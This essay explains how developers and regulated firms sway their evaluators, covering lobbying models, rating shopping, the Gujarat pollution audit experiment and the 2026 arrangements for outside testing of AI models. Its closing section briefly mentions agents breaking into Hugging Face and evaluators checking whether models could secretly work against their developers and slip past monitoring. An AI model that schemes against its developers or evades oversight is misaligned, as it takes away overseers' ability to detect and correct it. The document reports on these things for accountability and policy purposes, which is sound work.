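In the example, 80% of problems are small and 20% are large, and each may call for a change in either direction. The group wants a change of 1 for a small problem and 2 for a large one. The legislature wants slightly less, 0.9 and 1.8 respectively. The agency always makes a change of 1. The legislature's loss is the squared distance between the change made and the change it wants.

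The group takes small problems to the agency, which does exactly what the group wants, and large ones to the legislature. The legislature can therefore infer that any problem it hears about is large. It would lose 3.24 by doing nothing about a large problem, so it holds hearings. If there were no agency, the group would take every problem to the legislature. The legislature would then lose only 1.296 on average by doing nothing, so it would never hold hearings. With the agency, its average loss is 0.408.

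Boehmke and colleagues argue that the legislature could be worse off with an agency that is a closer ally. An agency that made a change of 0.89 for small problems would suit the legislature better than one that made a change of 1. But the group would then prefer the legislature's 0.9 to the agency's 0.89 and would bring every problem to the legislature, so hearings would no longer be worthwhile.

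The example supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because it assumes that the legislature responds to lobbyists by holding hearings. If everybody expected the legislature to ignore lobbyists, the group would take all its problems to the agency. The legislature would then lose 0.136 with the original agency and 0.128 with the closer ally, by the same calculation, both far less than 0.408. Boehmke and colleagues note that the ally principle holds again if the legislature can give up its authority completely. The example still supports the narrower point that lobbying the legislature instead of the agency can signal an important problem.

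Their case study is the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. In the 1970s it grew more activist than Congress, and Congress responded by confirming the agency's power to make rules for whole industries. A 1975 law also opened its rule-making to more outside comment and funded groups to take part. This fits the idea that Congress wanted consumer groups to take ordinary complaints to the agency, but it fits equally well with the idea that Congress thought consumer protection would win votes.

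The signal also depends on the group and the legislature wanting nearly the same thing. A developer that always wants weaker conditions will go wherever it expects them to be weakest, so the legislature can learn little about the risk from its choice.

### When the developer designs the test

In the cases so far, the developer already has evidence and decides whether to show it. The developer may also design the test that produces the evidence. *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (Li 2024) studies a lobbyist who designs a test to persuade an official who wants to appear competent.

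Here the official is the evaluator and the lobbyist is a developer that always wants release. Suppose 30% of systems are safe. Half of all evaluators are able and know whether a system is safe, while the rest must rely on the developer's test. An evaluator puts a weight of 1 on making the right decision and a weight of 1 on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that it is able. The evaluator sees how the test works and what the result is. The public sees neither, but learns what the evaluator decided and whether that decision was right.

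The developer does best with a test that passes every safe system and as many dangerous ones as possible while the evaluator is still willing to release whatever passes. Without career stakes, the test can pass 43% of the dangerous systems. Out of 100 systems, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 dangerous ones then pass, so a system that passes has an even chance of being safe, which is just enough for the evaluator to release it. The developer gains a great deal from this test, but the public gains nothing, because an evaluator that relies on it is wrong 30% of the time, the same as if it refused every system.

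Career stakes make the evaluator more reluctant to release a system that passes. Able evaluators refuse the dangerous systems that pass, while less able ones release them. A correct refusal is therefore a better sign of ability than a correct release, and an evaluator who goes against a known lobbyist looks competent. If a system that passes has only an even chance of being safe, the evaluator now prefers to refuse it. To get it released, the developer has to make a pass stronger evidence of safety.

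Let *x* be the share of dangerous systems that pass and *m* the chance that a system that passes is safe, so *m* = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*x*). The public thinks an evaluator is able with probability 1/2 after a correct release, 1/(2 − *x*) after a correct refusal and 0 after a mistake. The evaluator is just willing to release when

2*m* − 1 = (1 − *m*)/(2 − *x*) − *m*/2.

The left side is what it gains in accuracy by releasing, and the right side is what it loses in reputation. The solution is *x* ≈ 0.40, so career stakes reduce false passes slightly, from 43% to about 40%.

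| What evaluators care about and the public knows | Dangerous systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is safe | Wrong decisions by an evaluator that relies on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No career stakes | 43% | 50% | 30% |
| Career stakes, lobbyist's side known, outcomes published | 40% | 52% | 28% |
| Career stakes, lobbyist's side known, outcomes hidden | 28% | 60% | 20% |
| Career stakes, lobbyist's side unknown, outcomes published | 46% | 48% | 32% |

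#### Why publishing outcomes can reduce information

When the public never learns who was right, an evaluator gets credit for refusing even if the refusal was a mistake. This makes refusing more attractive, so the developer has to offer a much better test to persuade the evaluator. Publishing outcomes removes the unearned credit and lets the developer persuade the evaluator with less evidence.

This seems to contradict the earlier results of Maskin and Tirole, in which evaluators behaved better when people were more likely to learn the consequences. In their model, the official's information was fixed, so only its use mattered. In Li's model, the developer always supplies just enough information for the evaluator to follow the test. A regulator should still hesitate to hide outcomes because of this result. It would also lose its evidence about which evaluators are able, and in Holmström's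 model that evidence motivates them to work.

#### Disclosing what lobbyists want

In the last row of the table, the public knows that somebody lobbied the evaluator but not for which decision. The lobbyist is equally likely to be a developer that wanted release or a rival that wanted refusal. A rival doesn't need to provide evidence, because an uninformed evaluator would refuse anyway. Evaluators that rely on lobbyists therefore refuse more often than before, and a correct release becomes the better sign of ability. It raises the evaluator's reputation to 67%, compared with 56% for a correct refusal.

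The developer can exploit this with a worse test. The evaluator will release a system that is more likely to be dangerous than safe, because being right about it would look so impressive. When the developer is the one lobbying, such an evaluator is wrong more often than if it ignored the test.

Li therefore favours registers that disclose what lobbyists want. Many countries, including the United States, require lobbyists to disclose only who they are and whom they lobby. That isn't enough to show which side they are on, because established firms sometimes lobby for stricter rules. Publishing the developer's actual recommendation would help further. In the example with a known lobbyist and published outcomes, it would cut false passes from 40% to 32%, since an evaluator that correctly rejected a public recommendation would prove its ability.

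If lobbyists' aims have to stay secret, publishing outcomes can become useful again. Suppose only one lobbyist in ten wants release. With outcomes hidden, the developer could pass about 86% of dangerous systems, because releasing a system would make the developer appear to have private knowledge. Publishing outcomes lowers this to 54%.

All of this requires that the developer can make its test as informative as necessary. If even the best available test can't persuade an ambitious evaluator, the evaluator will sometimes refuse a system that is probably safe in order to look competent, so career stakes make decisions worse. The evaluator must also understand the test, because if it can't tell how many dangerous systems would pass, making the test stricter won't earn the developer more trust.

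### Evidence as a way to gain influence

A developer may supply evidence partly because this wins the evaluator over. *Regulatory capture and quality* treats capture as a change in the evaluator's preferences caused by the industry's efforts, some of which also produce information that improves the regulation. The prospect of influence gives the industry a reason to produce more of this information, so the principal does not generally do best by appointing a perfect ally and making it immune to capture.

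In the running example, suppose the evaluator knows nothing about *t*. A set of studies would cut the regulator's loss from uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.020, but working on them with the developer would make the evaluator more lenient by 0.1, which adds 0.010 for a total loss of 0.030. If the evaluator were immune to influence and the developer therefore did no studies, the loss would stay at 0.083. The regulator is better off with the studies as long as the shift toward leniency is below about 0.25. If the developer could gain the same influence through dinners and conferences instead, the loss would be 0.093. The regulator benefits from an evaluator who is open to influence only where the developer can't get that influence without providing the evidence, and where the evaluator can tell real studies from padding.

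The regulator can also respond by changing the evaluator's discretion, as in *Delegation, capture and endogenous information structures* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2022). An interest group likes an agency that shares its views, but the legislature gives such an agency less discretion, and the resulting rigid rules hurt the group too.

The running example shows the size of this effect. The evaluator knows *t*, the developer wants *t* − 0.3, and the regulator sets the best floor given the leniency it sees in the evaluator. The developer's average loss is 0.090 with a neutral evaluator. With one that shares the developer's views completely, the loss is still 0.072, because the regulator imposes a floor of 0.3 and every system with *t* below 0.6 gets the same conditions. The loss is smallest, at 0.045, when the evaluator is too lenient by about 0.16. Even a developer that could choose the evaluator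 would therefore pick one much less lenient than itself, provided the regulator could see the leniency and adjust the floor.

Lefebvre and Martimort also find that groups whose views are close to the legislature's collect relevant information, while more extreme groups stay poorly informed. The developer that most opposes the regulator may therefore have little to reveal, even if it could easily have run the tests. In their analysis, this pattern of information leads the legislature to allow more discretion under broad circumstances.

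### When the developer decides when to stop

A developer that pays for its own tests can stop as soon as the results are good enough. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that tests continuously while everyone watches the results. The applicant wants approval whether or not its product is good. It applies once the evidence just meets the standard, and gives up when success looks too unlikely to justify more testing.

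Suppose half of all systems are sound. Releasing a sound system is worth 1 to the regulator and releasing an unsound one is worth −2, so the regulator is willing to release a system once its chance of being sound reaches 2/3. The table uses a simplified version of the model in which delay does no harm. With a release standard of 2/3, testing costs enough that the developer gives up when the chance of soundness falls to 30%.

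| Chance of soundness required | Developer gives up at | Sound systems released | Unsound systems released | Regulator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 30% | 73% | 36% | 0 |
| 77% | 40% | 43% | 13% | 0.087 |
| 80% | 43% | 30% | 8% | 0.076 |
| 85% | Never starts | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With the lowest standard, the regulator gains nothing from the testing, because the developer stops exactly where the regulator is indifferent between release and refusal. A tougher standard makes each release safer but also makes the developer give up sooner, so more of the sound systems never reach the market. The best standard here is about 77%.

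The regulator will find it hard to keep to that standard, because once the evidence reaches 77%, it loses nothing from further tests and will want to ask for more. In this example, a developer that expects such requests never starts testing. In the full model, delay hurts the regulator too, so it eventually stops asking, but it still demands more evidence than the standard it would have chosen in advance. Both sides therefore gain if the regulator commits to a more lenient standard before testing begins. Henry and Ottaviani relate this to American drug regulation, where a 1938 law led to the Food and Drug Administration being able to demand more evidence, and amendments in 1962 moved it towards setting standards in advance.

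They also find that if testing is expensive enough, society does best when the applicant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, as in the first row. That calculation includes the applicant's profits as well as the evaluator's gains and losses, so a regulator concerned only with safety has no reason to follow it.

The model also assumes that the developer can't hide bad results. Either the results are public, or the developer can prove them and the evaluator knows how long the testing lasted. Without that knowledge, the evaluator can't tell a short, successful series of tests from the best part of a long one. If an unsound system passes a test by luck 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. A developer that can choose among several evaluators' verdicts can similarly present only the most favorable one.

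In the experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants acting as researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and they did so largely as theory predicts. Participants acting as evaluators departed significantly from the predicted behaviour, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

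## Deciding who appoints, pays and checks the evaluator

A developer that can't persuade an evaluator may still be able to hire a different one. In many markets, the firm being evaluated chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether anyone else sees the findings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor directly.

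A short-staffed regulator has good reason to accept this arrangement, because it gets expertise somebody else pays for. In March 2025, 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), and the national government brought in private auditors that year to fill the gap. But the evaluator now has to please the firm it evaluates, and the regulator may see only the verdicts that the firm likes.

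### Shopping among honest evaluators

Suppose three honest, unbiased evaluators test the system in the running example. Their tests are imperfect, so each verdict equals *t* plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The developer shows the regulator only the most lenient verdict.

The largest of three independent standard normal errors averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so the verdict the regulator sees is too favourable by about 0.85σ on average, even though nobody has lied. The average bias is 0.56σ with two evaluators, 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten.

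If σ is 0.1 and the regulator sets the strictness that the verdict recommends, its average loss is as follows.

| What the regulator sees | Average error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's verdict, with no shopping | None | 0.0100 |
| Best of three, taken at face value | 0.085 too lenient | 0.0128 |
| Best of three, with 0.085 added back | None | 0.0056 |
| All three verdicts, averaged | None | 0.0033 |

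A regulator that knows the developer consulted three evaluators can correct for this and do better than with a single verdict, because even the most lenient of three verdicts carries some information from the other two. But the regulator has to know the number, because if it adds the 0.085 correction when the developer consulted only one evaluator, its loss rises to 0.0172.

Skreta and Veldkamp used a model of this kind in 2009 to explain why inflated credit ratings became a serious problem only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, even though bond issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s. They argue that assets became more complex, so honest raters disagreed more, which made shopping for a rating more worthwhile. In the running example, shopping among three evaluators gains the developer 0.17 if σ is 0.2, but only 0.017 if σ is 0.02, which may not be worth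 two extra fees.

Shopping for a favorable evaluator yields less when evaluators use the same methods, because they make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gain from shopping halves. Second and third opinions from these evaluators are also less useful to the regulator.

Shopping also favours lenient evaluators. If one of the three sincerely applies a standard that is one standard deviation more lenient, it will give the most favourable verdict about 63% of the time, and each of the others about 18%. If the developer pays only for the verdict it uses, the lenient evaluator earns on average more than three times as much as either rival, and the rivals lose business unless they relax their standards.

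### When reputation keeps evaluators honest

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that are tempted to inflate ratings and issuers that shop for good ones. A rating agency posts a fee, studies an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, so an agency that proposes a bad rating earns nothing. If the agency gives a good rating to an investment it believes is bad, and the investment fails, investors ignore its later ratings.

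Let *e* be the chance that the agency's information is right, *p* the chance that a bad investment fails, φ the fee and *R* the value of the agency's future business. Before seeing any information, everyone thinks the investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and good investments never fail. An agency that passes an investment it believes is bad therefore loses its reputation with probability *ep*, and stays honest only if

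*epR* ≥ φ.

With *e* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, the evaluator's future business has to be worth at least 5.6 times the fee. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% of bad investments fail, it has to be worth at least 22 times the fee. So reputation restrains the evaluator least when failures are rare, which is also when people are least inclined to check its work.

Even this result overstates how well reputation keeps agencies honest, because the model assumes that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake once an investment has failed. Bolton and colleagues call that assumption somewhat extreme. Reputation has even less effect when clients are large, since losing one costs the agency more than a single fee. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that American regulators examined, 12 firms accounted for 80% of the business.

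A rating agency's incentive to inflate also depends on who reads its ratings. In the model, some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money or because rules oblige them to buy highly rated assets. The more investors take ratings at face value, the more an inflated rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it.

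In the model, adding a second honest agency makes the outcome worse, because the issuer can publish whichever rating it prefers and sell at too high a price to trusting investors. This harm disappears if issuers have to buy and publish both ratings. But the same three economists had earlier found that competition reduces overselling by banks that recommend their own products. A regulator therefore has no general reason to limit the number of evaluators, but it should be wary of adding evaluators whose verdicts the developer can discard.

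### Evidence from credit ratings

The most direct evidence comes from comparing rating agencies paid by different parties. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, the difference can't be explained by one agency rating safer firms.

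Griffin and Tang studied a single rating agency and found that it often adjusted the output of its own credit models before settling on a rating, usually upwards. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

Bolton and colleagues review several other studies that fit their model. These studies found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, that large issuers of structured products got more favourable ratings, and that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell where the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. Each of these patterns has other possible causes. For example, large issuers may have had better products, and agencies could have misjudged house prices in a boom without trying to please clients.

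Some evidence suggests that an evaluator's incentives do not always favor leniency. Skreta and Veldkamp note that upgrades were more common than downgrades during decades when issuers paid for ratings, which would be surprising if payment by the issuer always inflated the first rating. Investment banks also preferred to hire accurate analysts, which suggests that some of the evaluator's potential employers value accuracy. Losing its reputation can also destroy an evaluator, as when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, although the prospect of that loss came too late to protect Enron's investors.

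### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike the studies of ratings, a two-year experiment by Duflo and colleagues compared arrangements assigned at random. They ran it with the pollution control board of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The board corresponds to the regulator in the running example, the auditors to the evaluator and the factories to the developer.

Since 1996, a court order had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was meant to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 factories a year, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

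Factories nevertheless paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, it changed four things.

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
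- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

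The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these factories without telling the auditors beforehand, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
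| Extra readings reported as compliant, compared with back-checks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, tiny particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

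Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run cleaner that day, so the auditors may not have caused all of the gap between audits and back-checks. But audits had fixed dates in both groups, so advance notice can't explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system.

Better auditors did not cause the difference either. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year), and the same firm reported fewer compliant readings at factories where it worked under the new rules. In Gujarat, at least, auditors could report much more accurately once they had a reason to, although some psychologists have argued that auditors who are close to their clients cannot be impartial however hard they try.

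#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the fall was almost entirely in water pollution, and the change in air pollution alone was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also raise the estimate, which drops from 0.21 to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

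The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts because the board rarely punished smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half. More accurate evaluation changed factories' behavior only where they expected the board to act on it.

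Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, but they warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

#### Why nobody can credit a single element

Each treated factory got the whole package, so the experiment can't show what any one part would have done alone. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would probably have failed without the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks can keep the extra money and invent the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work, which works against the back-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little can't afford to take the measurements.

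There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But the number of audit firms in the new system also rose from 18 to 27 that year, so accuracy pay may not explain the whole increase. At factories under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately if they had recently been back-checked there.

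Fear of exclusion seems to have mattered too. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor who invented every reading in the second year would have saved that amount and lost at most 17,500 rupees in accuracy pay. On these averages, auditors had a financial reason to be honest only if they also expected to lose future work by cheating.

Gujarat later adopted a version of the scheme. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, in 2012 the board approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors and each factory pays a fixed price for its audit. In the experiment, by contrast, a central fund paid the auditors and accuracy affected their pay, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how well the permanent scheme works.

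### Choosing the rules

#### Who assigns the evaluator

If a third party assigns evaluators, a developer can't reward a lenient evaluator with more work or get around an unfavorable verdict by hiring someone else. Random assignment by software also protects the regulator's staff from pressure over whom to send.

A drawback of assigning evaluators at random is that the draw ignores expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an evaluator needs time to learn a complicated client's affairs. A random draw also gives the regulator an evaluator with an average bias, when it may have reason to prefer a particular bias, so the regulator should decide who is eligible before the draw.

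Whoever controls the list of eligible evaluators becomes worth lobbying. India's 2025 Environment Audit Rules create a new agency to certify auditors. Debadityo Sinha, who leads climate and ecosystems work at the think tank Vidhi Legal, told Mongabay India that the agency could become pliant to industry or government unless it is kept independent. Auditors will be assigned projects at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, but Mongabay India reports that firms can also hire auditors to check their own compliance. A regulator that allows both should not let audits by hired auditors replace audits by randomly assigned ones.

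#### Who pays

Under pooled funding, developers or the public pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluator regardless of the verdict. The developer can then no longer withhold the fee over an unwelcome verdict. A fixed price that the developer pays in advance gives much of the same protection without a fund. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the three main rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay upfront for ratings of some securities, whether or not the issuers liked the result.

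A fixed fee can lead to careless work. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency that gets the same fee whatever it does has no reason to invest in accuracy, so they recommend that a regulator oversee its methods. A fixed fee can also remove a reward for accuracy, since there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for it could charge more even under Gujarat's old system. Someone also has to set the fee, and if it is below the cost of proper testing, the evaluator will be independent of the developer but will not do the tests.

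The regulator should also look at its own income. Permits are the biggest source of revenue for several Indian pollution boards, which gives them a financial reason to welcome favourable audits.

#### Repeat audits of a sample

Repeating a fifth of the audits costs far less than repeating all of them and can deter false reports almost as well. An auditor who invents reports for all 15 clients has a 96% chance of having at least one checked in a random 20% sample. Repeat audits also build a record of each auditor's accuracy before any accident happens, so career stakes can begin to reward good work, as they do in Holmström's model.

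Repeat audits are only as reliable as the back-checkers who do them. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might in time begin to collude with the auditors. In Gujarat, the back-checkers came from colleges that could not audit the same factories, so they had less of a stake in the result. Repeat audits are also harder to use when the system has changed between the two tests, or when the verdict depends on judgement, because two honest evaluators may disagree.

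The regulator must decide in advance whose finding counts when evaluators disagree. According to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*, India's new rules give an official's report priority over a private auditor's, but only with written reasons and a senior officer's approval. This lets the regulator correct a bad audit, but it also lets a developer with a friendly official overturn a good one. Requiring written reasons makes that misuse easier to detect.

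#### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can work for the same developer. An evaluator that must leave soon has less future income to protect, and it knows that a successor will look at the same system. But each new evaluator has to learn the system from the beginning, and will probably miss things at first that the old one would have noticed.

Gujarat's old three-year limit did not prevent false reporting. The factory still chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency kept bringing in work from other factories. Rotation seems more useful when someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor. Before the 2002 reforms, three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of requiring companies to rotate their auditors, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

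A cooling-off period makes a job with the developer a weaker reward by delaying it. But the wait also makes the evaluator's post less attractive to people with industry skills, and the simulated effect of lengthening the American restriction from one year to two was tiny. India also bars auditors from auditing firms they have previously advised. This prevents evaluators from judging their own earlier work, but in a field with few experts it may exclude the people who know most.

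#### A right to publish

An evaluator with a right to publish can release its verdict whether or not the developer agrees. If every evaluator publishes, the regulator in the earlier example sees all three verdicts instead of only the best one, and its loss falls from 0.0128 to 0.0033. Bolton and colleagues find that combining upfront fees with compulsory disclosure removes both inflated ratings and shopping for ratings from their model, while upfront fees alone do not remove the shopping.

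Published reports may reveal trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse the system, and an evaluator who wants attention may prefer a dramatic finding. A developer who expects the results to be published may also sound out evaluators informally and hire only those who seem friendly, or avoid evaluation altogether. In Gujarat, around 30% of the factories in the study submitted no audit in a given year, although audits were compulsory for eligible factories, and there were signs that these included especially dirty factories. If evaluators have a right to publish, developers should therefore have a duty to be evaluated.

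If full publication is too risky, the developer could be required to register each evaluation before it starts. The regulator would then at least know whether it had seen the only verdict or the best of five, and could ask to see the others in confidence.

### Signs that someone has influenced the evaluator

One sign of bias is a cluster of results just inside a limit. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported 37% of readings across all pollutants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 10% of back-check readings fell in that range. If the true share is 10%, an honest evaluator taking 20 independent readings would expect about two in that range, and would get seven or more only about once in 400 times.

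Clustering can have innocent explanations too. A factory may cut pollution just enough to comply, or the government may have set the limit at a level that most factories could already meet. In either case the true readings would also cluster, but back-checks in Gujarat showed that they did not. A lax evaluator can hide good performance as well as bad. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, apparently because inventing a result just inside the limit cost less than documenting how clean a factory really was.

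The gap between an evaluator's findings and repeat audits is more informative, as long as the regulator looks at its direction. Honest errors should go both ways. Errors that nearly always favour the developer suggest influence or a lenient bias, while errors that are nearly always too strict suggest an evaluator who is cautious or fears blame. A single gap proves little, and the regulator may need many repeat audits to detect a bias. If the difference between two honest readings typically varies by one standard deviation, it takes about 45 pairs of readings to clearly distinguish an average understatement of 0.30 standard deviations, as in Gujarat, from chance. A regulator that oversees only a handful of evaluations a year may never collect that many.

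The regulator can look for other signs in the meantime. A fee below the cost of the work, as in Gujarat, suggests that the evaluator is skipping some of it. Adjustments to test results after contact with the developer deserve attention if they all go the same way, like those Griffin and Tang found. The regulator can also compare an evaluator's verdicts for large and small clients, or for clients that chose the evaluator and clients it was assigned. A difference could come from the clients themselves, so it is best to send those cases for a repeat audit first.

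## How AI developers can influence their outside evaluators in 2026

Factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors until an experiment took both powers away. AI developers still choose the organisations that test their systems, and control what those organisations can see, for how long, and often what they can publish. Each of these powers gives a developer an opportunity to influence its evaluators. There is much less evidence that developers have actually done so, such as reports that changed after a developer objected.

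The evaluators are mostly small nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. Few people outside the field paid attention to this work until July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

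In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, which the industry calls embedded evaluation. On 29 September, executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation among its safety measures. The one-page accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, does not specify how to carry out the reviews.

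### Who makes the release decision

The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform the company's release decisions. The evaluator only advises the developer, which gains the most from release.

An evaluator that finds a serious problem can't stop a release by itself. It can tell the developer and, if its contract allows, the public or a regulator. Its advice may still change what the developer does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst possible misuse. OpenAI changed its tests in response and published its reasons for not adopting some of their recommendations.

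OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four organisations that will work inside the company. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the agreements at length.

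| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it (six people for four months) | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or trade-secret reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well OpenAI's monitoring works | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
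| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones is not a neutral source, because its parent company is suing OpenAI. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved.

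### Money

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models. It says that no payment depends on the results, but an evaluator may still hope that OpenAI will hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will stop getting work.

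Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. It says the urgency of the task justifies this, but that in the long term funding should come from a common pool or from governments.

Accenture also helps Anthropic win business customers. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee by upsetting Anthropic. When NPR raised this conflict of interest for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that do not mention it.

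The conflict of interest is documented, but there is no public evidence that Faculty has softened a finding. Reuters reports that the details of Faculty's access and reporting were not yet final when Anthropic announced the arrangement in September.

METR refuses money from AI companies. It lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. CNBC reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once described an earlier policy that allowed donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and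 supplied less than half of its funding.

SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the costs of an assessment and accepts nothing from others. Its public reports disclose which arrangement applies.

#### The claims about METR's donors

In September 2026 the newsletter writer Kevin Bass argued, in a post with nearly five million views, that METR indirectly depends on Anthropic's success for funding. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic. Bass claims that Moskovitz's shares help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these organisations support METR.

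Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed these claims without checking them. It also cited a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion.

Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all of the shares and that he does not benefit from them personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR states in its conflict policy that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it tries to keep its funding broad and independent. That policy covers payments from the companies, but Bass's complaint is about an investor.

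Moskovitz confirms the shareholding, but the rest is an allegation. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is named on METR's list of supporters, though the list also mentions "many others". Even if some of METR's money came from either of them, Bass would still have to show that it led METR to treat Anthropic more gently. Moskovitz's reply doesn't settle the question either, because a foundation has more to give away when its shares rise, whether or not the donor benefits personally.

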